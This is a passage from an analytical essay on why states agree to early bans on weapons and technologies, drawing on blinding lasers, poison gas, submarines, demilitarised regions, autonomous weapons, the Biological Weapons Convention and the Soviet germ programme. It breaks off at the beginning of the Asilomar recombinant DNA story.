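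The protocol probably prevented enormous harm. In 2009, a NASA-led team simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. But such estimates assume that without the treaty, nobody would ever have acted. The NASA simulation let production of ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 3 percent a year for decades, even as the ozone hole deepened and people got sunburnt within minutes. Governments would surely have done something before the damage got that bad, so the treaty's real contribution was to get them to act together and decades sooner.

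The Montreal Protocol does not count as early restraint under the strict definition, because the ozone layer was already damaged and governments knew it. It counts under the looser definition, since the parties agreed to end production of CFCs well before the damage reached the scale that people feared. Only the 1970s bans on CFCs in spray cans came before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, and they restricted the use that was easiest to give up.

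## Was the banned weapon worth having? Blinding lasers, poison gas and autonomous weapons

The countries that banned CFC spray cans in the 1970s acted early, but other sprays worked almost as well. If Royse was right, early bans on weapons should also succeed only when armies can manage without the weapon. Blinding lasers are a good test because states banned them in 1995, before any known use in battle.

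### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s, at first to measure the distance to a target. A laser can also blind people. The eye focuses the beam onto its light-sensitive back layer, the retina, and a strong beam can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light.

*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) traces American work on these weapons to contracts in 1975 and 1976 for lasers on attack helicopters. Companies later designed versions for vehicles and individual soldiers. Military studies described the weapons as "highly effective force multipliers", so some officers thought they were worth having. Their main weakness was that the beam could not reach anyone behind cover.

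In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, wrote in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons objected, while most others had never heard of them and thought they were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations that year and again in 1987, also without success.

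Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts. Opponents of a ban had argued that soldiers would rather be blind than dead, and that blindness was no worse than many other wounds, so one meeting brought together doctors and psychiatrists to compare the injuries of war. The last meeting was attended by 37 officials from 22 countries. Participants disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding people with lasers, but most wanted a specific rule. They suggested adding it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can attach a separate protocol for each kind of weapon.

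Most governments were still not very interested. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention in order to strengthen its rules on landmines, and only persistent pressure from Sweden kept other subjects open. When government experts finally discussed lasers in August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke supported a ban. By January 1995 there were 25 supporters. The United States was the only country that opposed any protocol, but the conference would probably require consensus, so one objection could block it.

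Doswald-Beck thought two weapons helped the campaign that year because, although they had injured nobody, officials could no longer dismiss the danger as remote. In the spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, promising in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was also about to buy the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

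Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May 1995, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty against them. The negotiators set aside only four half-days for the subject. During the talks the Pentagon ordered the army to stop work on the Laser Countermeasure System, and on 13 October the conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from sale.

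### What the protocol leaves legal

The protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". It also bans transferring them to anyone. The definition closely follows Perry's announcement, so the ban covers roughly what the United States had already decided to give up.

| Type of laser | Status under the protocol |
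|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind permanently | States may not use or transfer it, but may develop and produce it |
| Dazzler, designed to blind temporarily | Lawful |
| Range-finder that blinds someone by accident | Lawful if the army takes all feasible precautions |
| Laser aimed at enemy sensors | Lawful, even if it incidentally blinds someone |
| Laser designed to burn or kill people | Not covered |

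Ten states had wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive.

Dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people temporarily, are hard to separate from lasers that blind permanently. Doswald-Beck pointed out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. Britain put dazzlers on its warships in the early 1980s, and American forces later used them in Iraq. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing a military laser at an American aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring the eyes of two crew members.

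The exception for optical equipment is another gap. A soldier who aims a laser at a camera may blind a bystander by accident. But a laser does nothing to a pair of binoculars, so aiming at them can only blind the person holding them, and Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call this incidental. Some military lawyers wanted more freedom than the exception gave. Peters described a US Army memorandum, written less than three weeks after the conference, which claimed that states had meant to ban only the mass blinding of soldiers, not of individuals. Perry rejected this interpretation the following May.

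*To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest essay on the legal website Just Security, objects that an army may burn a soldier to death with a laser but may not blind him. It argues that lawmakers should regulate the effects of weapons instead of banning particular devices, because a ban reflects what people knew about a technology when they wrote it. If blinding lasers would often have replaced deadlier weapons, states gave up more than it seems. But armies can still use dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily, for much the same purpose. This weakens the objection and suggests that states gave up little.

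### A model or a poor precedent

In 2015 Human Rights Watch urged governments to treat the laser protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Its paper *Precedent for Preemption* found the same worries in both debates, including harm to civilians and the risk that the weapons would spread.

The likely spread of a weapon helps explain why a country might give it up even though it works. The Red Cross had warned that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts expected rich countries to be the only ones with them for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this prospect helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. A state deciding whether to support a ban should therefore consider how it would be affected once its enemies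 had the weapon too, which Royse's rule leaves out.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that the ban had worked, writing that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in war. But she thought it had worked because states gave up little. They understood exactly what the weapon did, they could often do the same job with dazzlers, and they kept all their other lasers. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than any person and go where no soldier would survive.

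Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare", while autonomous weapons might revolutionise it. It concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was all the more urgent. Crootof replied that this did not address how willing states would be to give them up. Her argument is stronger on that question, because states have more reason to refuse a ban on a weapon that could transform war, even though there is also more reason to want one.

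Still, sceptics cannot explain this case as easily as she suggests. The United States had worked on these weapons for 20 years and was about to buy one, yet it went from opposing any protocol to supporting one in less than eight months. Its armed forces may have valued the weapon enough to resist a ban while few people were paying attention, but not enough to defend it in public. The United States did not formally join the protocol until 2009.

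### Poison gas in two world wars

The countries that agreed to ban gas shells at the Hague conference of 1899 gave up even less, because no army had them yet. They promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. France and Germany joined, and Britain followed in 1907, but the United States stayed out.

The evasions began in the first months of the First World War. French troops used small tear-gas grenades, and in October 1914 German guns fired shells that contained shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so spreading the chemical was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards the French. German officials could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the French lines, but the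 Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. Britain released chlorine that September, and by 1916 both sides were firing shells whose only purpose was to spread poison, which plainly broke the rule. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war and injured around a million more.

A ban can fail later even if states give up little when they sign it. The 1899 declaration required no sacrifice until armies were stuck in trenches and desperate for a way through, and then keeping it seemed a great sacrifice. Early bans may be easy to agree on because nobody yet knows how useful the weapon will be, but that also makes it impossible to know whether they will hold.

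States tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas and germ weapons in war. This time the ban came after enormous harm. The protocol did not ban making or storing gas, and many governments reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas, so in practice they gave up only first use.

In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against one another. Germany also had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. The chemist Otto Ambros later said he told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. He was wrong, but the mistake may have made Hitler more cautious. Winston Churchill had publicly threatened in 1942 to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. In 1944 he asked his military chiefs to study using gas before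 Germany did. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate and partly because gas would slow the Allied armies in France.

Restraint failed where the victims could not retaliate with gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China. Germany murdered enormous numbers of Jews and other prisoners with gas in its death camps while refusing to use it against armies that could retaliate.

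Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why countries held back from using gas. In 1945 some American officers proposed using it against the Japanese defenders of Iwo Jima, when Japan had little chance of hitting back at American cities. Their superiors refused, even though the United States burned Tokyo with incendiary bombs in March and dropped two atomic bombs in August. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas had acquired a stigma that other terrible weapons lacked, and that the failed ban of 1899 had helped to create it by marking gas out as different before anyone had used it. This supports Percy and Renic's view that a broken rule can still be useful, though soldiers also disliked gas because it could blow back and because troops who advanced through it had to fight in masks.

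Some invented figures show how stigma and retaliation can work together. Suppose an army would gain 10 units by using gas first and lose 30 if the enemy retaliated. First use is then worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below one in three. If the army would also lose 4 units to stigma, through angry allies or hostile neutral countries, the chance has to be below one in five. Against an enemy that cannot retaliate, the loss from stigma would have to exceed 10 units to prevent an attack, and for Italy it evidently did not.

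### Submarines

Submarines had no such stigma, and states had much less success limiting them. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, and in 1921 Britain, whose trade submarines threatened, proposed abolishing them. Other naval powers refused both times. In 1930 the naval powers settled for a rule that submarines must not sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew are in a place of safety. Germany accepted the rule in 1936.

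A submarine has no room for a ship's crew, and it becomes an easy target when it surfaces to give a warning. Obeying the rule meant giving up the surprise that made submarines worth having. In September 1939 a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, within hours of Britain's entry into the war. Within a year Germany had dropped nearly all its restrictions on submarine attacks around the British Isles. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

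The threat of retaliation prevented the use of gas but could not prevent submarine attacks on trade, because Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the limits on submarines, gas and the bombing of cities during the Second World War, and gave more weight to the habits of the armed forces than to retaliation. The German navy planned to attack trade with submarines, whereas the German army had never built its methods around gas. Legro argues that officers judge a weapon partly by how well it fits the war they expect to fight, so one country may find a weapon harder to give up than another country that has the same weapon.

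### Places nobody had armed

During the Cold War states also banned weapons from whole regions before anyone had put many weapons there.

| Treaty | What it bans | What the superpowers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica | Their forces everywhere else |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | Missiles on land, military satellites and the right to put conventional weapons in orbit |
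| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor, outside a 12-mile coastal zone | Submarines armed with nuclear missiles |

The superpowers already had something better than bombs in orbit or launchers on the seabed. A missile in a silo is easier to control than an orbiting bomb, which passes over its target only at certain times. A launcher fixed to the seabed would be hard to repair, while a submarine can move and hide.

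Antarctica was the most contested of the three. Seven countries claimed parts of it, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing there. The treaty put these claims aside without settling them. It also allowed the main parties to inspect one another's stations at any time, access of a kind the superpowers refused at home. They could accept it in Antarctica because the stations had no military secrets to reveal, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

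The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit soon faced a modest test. The Soviet Union developed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle. This would let it approach the United States from the south, which American radars did not cover. The American government decided that the missile complied with the treaty because its warhead would not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed the missile in 1969 and kept it until the early 1980s. Once an orbital weapon seemed useful, the Soviet government found a version that the treaty's wording allowed, much as Germany had done with gas.

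The ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit may soon face a harder test. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this, but that April it vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

Sceptics are right that these treaties required their members to give up little. But the treaties may have made later restraint easier, because no armed force built bases, budgets and careers around weapons on the seabed or in Antarctica, so nobody had to be persuaded to abandon them. The American laser programme had acquired a few defenders after 20 years. Restraint is easiest when a weapon is banned before it has defenders, provided it does not become much more valuable later.

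### Autonomous weapons

Governments are now debating whether to limit autonomous weapons under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. The subject at first moved much faster than lasers had, which Sweden had needed years to get anyone to consider. Crootof (2015) observed in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that a ban on autonomous weapons went from a proposal in a campaign group's report to the subject of a meeting with more than eighty states in little more than a year.

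Agreement has been much slower. States set up a formal group of experts in 2016 and adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but they have not agreed on a treaty. One problem is that they cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof, using a different definition, wrote that autonomous weapons were already in use. Some ships, for example, have long had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human command, and few people want to ban those. The Red Cross proposed a compromise in 2021, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and regulate the rest.

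Meanwhile, autonomous weapons reached the battlefield. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though it did not establish whether they had killed anyone on their own. The war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want such drones. Both sides jam the radio signals that connect a drone to its pilot, and a drone that can find its own target for the last part of its flight keeps working when the signal is lost. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) mentions growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in conflict zones in a few cases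 but are not yet widespread. A ban adopted now would probably come after the first harm but before large-scale harm.

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference like the one in 1995. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the reluctant countries as those that have the technology.

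All 128 members have to agree, so the supporters kept weakening their text to win over the few who objected. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced the changes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. At the start of the week, the proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and by about 2 a.m. on Saturday it was only an "instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the first phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

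States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Campaigners accused the major military powers of stalling to gain two more years to develop the weapons. Both descriptions are fair, since the members committed themselves to producing an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still veto it.

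This is roughly the result one would expect from the argument Crootof made eleven years earlier. In 1995 the last important opponent of a laser ban was the United States, which had good substitutes for the weapon and had not yet bought it. In 2026 the opponents include countries that are investing heavily in autonomous weapons, which have no full substitute in a war with constant jamming. These countries would also find it hard to check on one another, because the same drone can carry software that waits for a human command or software that doesn't. But one conference cannot show that the weapons will never be limited, since the American position on lasers looked just as firm in January 1995.

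Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want to negotiate it outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Governments did this with landmines after talks under the same convention disappointed them in 1996. Such a treaty might stigmatize autonomous weapons even in countries that refused to sign. But without Russia, the United States and Israel, most of the countries it bound would be giving up weapons they do not yet have.

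## Did the promises hold? The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments can also join a ban and secretly keep the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 member states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then violated it on an enormous scale.

### Germ warfare before the treaty

The convention came after biological weapons had done harm. During the First World War, German agents infected horses and mules bound for the Allied armies. From the 1930s, the Japanese army's Unit 731 in Manchuria deliberately infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases, killing thousands. In October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo, where about a hundred people died. In 1942, Japanese troops contaminated wells in Zhejiang province with germs that also infected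 their own soldiers. Estimates of the number of Chinese people killed by germ attacks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

Few people outside China knew this when governments began to discuss a ban. American officials wrote in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times. Yet American scientists had questioned the leaders of Unit 731 after the war, and the US government had shielded them from prosecution in return for their results.

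The convention counts as early restraint under the looser definition, because no single attack before it had come close to the harm people feared. In 1970 experts advising the World Health Organization estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax, released upwind of a city of half a million people, could kill 95,000 of them. But if the highest estimates for China are right, germ weapons had already killed on that scale there over several years.

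### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

The United States had been making germ weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would give them up, whatever other countries did. His government had spent about six months reviewing the subject, the first such review at presidential level.

The review found no compelling military advantage in the weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an attack. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and a contagious disease may spread back to the army that released it. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs and would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used them against Americans.

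But secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Their power may have been a reason to give them up, because poor countries could afford them more easily than nuclear weapons and might have used them to offset part of the American nuclear advantage. Nixon may have hoped to discourage other countries from building a "poor man's atomic bomb" by announcing that biological weapons were not worth having.

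Nixon's public case for giving up germ weapons was mostly moral. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics and harm to future generations. He also had a political reason. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes the heavy criticism the United States faced for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up germ weapons answered some of that criticism, while Nixon let the army keep using tear gas.

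The army destroyed its germ weapons over the next few years. The classified order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, limited future work to defence but allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where defence required it. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy it.

### A ban without inspections

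In 1969, Britain proposed that governments deal with germ weapons separately from chemical ones, which more armies wanted to keep. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both until March 1971, when it accepted a separate treaty on germ weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text within months.

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include protecting people from disease and from germ attacks. The convention also bans equipment designed to deliver germs as weapons. Members had nine months after it took effect to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use. They may not help anyone else acquire such weapons. The binding articles do not expressly ban research or using germs in war, though the Geneva Protocol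 of 1925 had already prohibited their use in war.

The convention's test of purpose has lasted well because it covers germs that nobody had thought of in 1972, including genetically engineered ones. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets instead set an exact weight limit, which armies later stopped observing. But purpose is hard to check. A laboratory may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs, and the anthrax and equipment can be the same in both cases.

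The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western officials doubted that inspectors could find a small laboratory. They also thought the risk was small, since the United States had already decided it could do without the weapons. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation.

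### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s its programme was small. Senior officers preferred nuclear weapons, and for decades Stalin and then Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1972 to build a much larger programme. Their diplomats were negotiating a ban on germ weapons at about the same time.

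Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind and that the state paid generously for weapons. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would ignore an offer of ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. He probably also argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new diseases. The programme also had a powerful supporter in the armed forces, General Yefim Smirnov.

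The United States may have unintentionally helped him. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret germ weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call this "a horrendous mistake". The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly prove that it had stopped. Still, the two historians could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

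The programme became the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in history. It included five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy chief, wrote of a network of more than forty sites, and in *Biohazard* he dates its growth from the time when Moscow endorsed the convention. Scientists tried to combine genes from different viruses and to disguise germs so that ordinary tests would miss them. In one project, they worked on a bacterium that would release a virus when a doctor gave the patient antibiotics.

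### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but for more than ten years nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove it. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the contaminated meat explanation in the United States, and several Western scientists thought it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

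Some of those scientists got into the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced the outbreak together from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that officials had used to pay compensation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that began at the military laboratory.

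Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illnesses, that Monday was the only day the wind blew along the strip. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. A cloud of spores from the laboratory could explain this pattern, but bad meat could not.

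Meselson and colleagues identified 66 deaths, but the full number is still uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Witnesses cited in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* put the number at about 105, and one article suggested as many as a thousand.

Even after an accident at an illegal Soviet weapons site in a city of 1.2 million people, other governments could not show that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. They learned how large the programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that it existed, and foreigners have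 never been allowed into the programme's main military laboratories.

### Iraq and other violators

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the ceasefire after the Gulf War required it to. By then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin, though it did not use them. United Nations inspectors uncovered the weapons program mainly by tracing Iraq's purchases. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 it admitted making germ weapons. It disclosed the filled bombs and warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month.

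South Africa joined the convention in 1975 and ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, mainly to make poisons for assassinations. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported on the compliance of four members: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It assessed that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

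### The long argument over verification

After the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programs came to light, governments tried to add inspections to the convention. They negotiated from 1995 to 2001 and produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept routine visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

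In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict the second objection. The first has some force too. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, two of which are secretly making weapons. If they recognise 90 percent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly suspect 5 percent of the innocent ones, they will on average suspect about 50 innocent laboratories and 1.8 guilty ones, so fewer than 4 percent of their suspects will be guilty.

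This argument is weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one. If inspectors visit five illegal sites and have a 30 percent chance of noticing something wrong at each, they have an 83 percent chance of noticing something at one or more of them (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the chances are independent. Inspections might therefore have made it very risky to run fifty hidden laboratories, even if they could easily have missed a single one.

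American biodefence work also showed how hard the test of purpose is to apply. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to find out how well it worked. The government considered this defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention's ban on devices for delivering germs. The United States would probably have called it a violation if another country had been caught doing the same.

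The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although several other delegations wanted to continue (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). Verification did not return to the agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. As of the group's December 2025 session, members had agreed on only about half of the draft report. Iran kept reopening points on which no other country supported it. Members made only modest progress at the next session, in February 2026 (CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026)).

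By August 2026 delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 percent of the text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process might collapse if they failed to finish (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). One of the hardest remaining questions was when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December with a warning from António Guterres that AI could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026).

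Even if the talks succeed, the convention will not have inspectors. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to help countries use biology peacefully. The delegates were still negotiating over what future discussions of verification should cover.

### What inspections did for the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives some idea of what inspections might have achieved. Its members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, most of them Russian and American. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. They had carried out more than 500 inspections in China alone by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

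They have been less successful with what countries did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force went on to use sarin and chlorine. The United States found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had all broken their commitments (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022). In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent used against a former spy in England in 2018 and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026).

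Inspections therefore worked well for thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons in known depots, but poorly for amounts small enough to carry in a perfume bottle. Germ weapons are closer to the second case, because a laboratory can keep a few vials and grow the rest when it needs them. Inspectors can still investigate after an attack and publicly name those responsible, as they did in Syria, but the biological convention has no permanent body to do this.

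### Did the convention make a difference?

Some people regard the convention as a failure because it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which had the most dangerous programme. The Soviet Union signed, cheated for almost 20 years and was never punished. On this view, the treaty may even have done harm by persuading other countries that they no longer needed to worry about germ weapons. Nixon had already decided to disarm before the treaty, though, so it was not the reason the United States gave up its weapons.

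Others point out that most countries have not developed biological weapons. No state has been proven to have carried out a large biological attack in war since the convention took effect in 1975. No member has left the convention, although any member can withdraw with three months' notice if it believes its supreme interests are at risk. Countries that break the convention do so in secret, unlike nuclear powers, which parade their missiles. A hidden weapon is hard to use as a threat, so violators lost part of the weapon's value.

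The number of violators is a poor guide to the treaty's success. The four countries in the State Department's 2025 report are about 2 percent of the members, but most of the other members never had the means or the desire to build germ weapons. If only 20 countries had both, four violators would be a fifth of them. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on such weapons. The fall from ten to four is weak evidence of progress, because American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme and wrongly believed in 2003 that Iraq still had one.

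The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of the weapons' limited usefulness. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s and the United States in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty cannot explain either decision. Both countries relied on nuclear weapons instead. If most countries with programmes had closed them just after joining, that would be stronger evidence that the treaty worked, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme after joining.

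Genetic engineering made it possible to design germs that suited armies better than natural ones. If low usefulness were the only thing holding countries back, we would expect more of them to have started programmes after the 1970s. The United States did not restart its own, even after it learned that the Soviet Union had broken the ban. This is some evidence that the ban itself held countries back, though the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and still had little need for biological weapons.

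Countries without nuclear weapons would be a better test. South Korea has an advanced biotechnology industry and a hostile neighbour that the United States accuses of making germ weapons, yet South Korea is not known to have made any. But it also has an alternative to germ weapons, because the United States has promised to defend it. To learn more, historians would need records from governments that considered germ weapons and decided against them, and few governments have opened such files. The treaty deserves a good deal of credit if officials thought the weapons would work but feared being caught breaking it, and little if they wrote that the weapons would not work.

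## Can researchers restrain themselves? Recombinant DNA and later moratoria

A month before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the danger that their own experiments might accidentally create a new disease. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, praise both events as successes. Governments negotiated the convention, whereas the scientists at Asilomar were restraining themselves.

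### The experiment that started the argument

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg's group hoped to learn how the virus causes cancer. Mertz described the plan in the summer of 1971 at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), her teacher there, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop at once, because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

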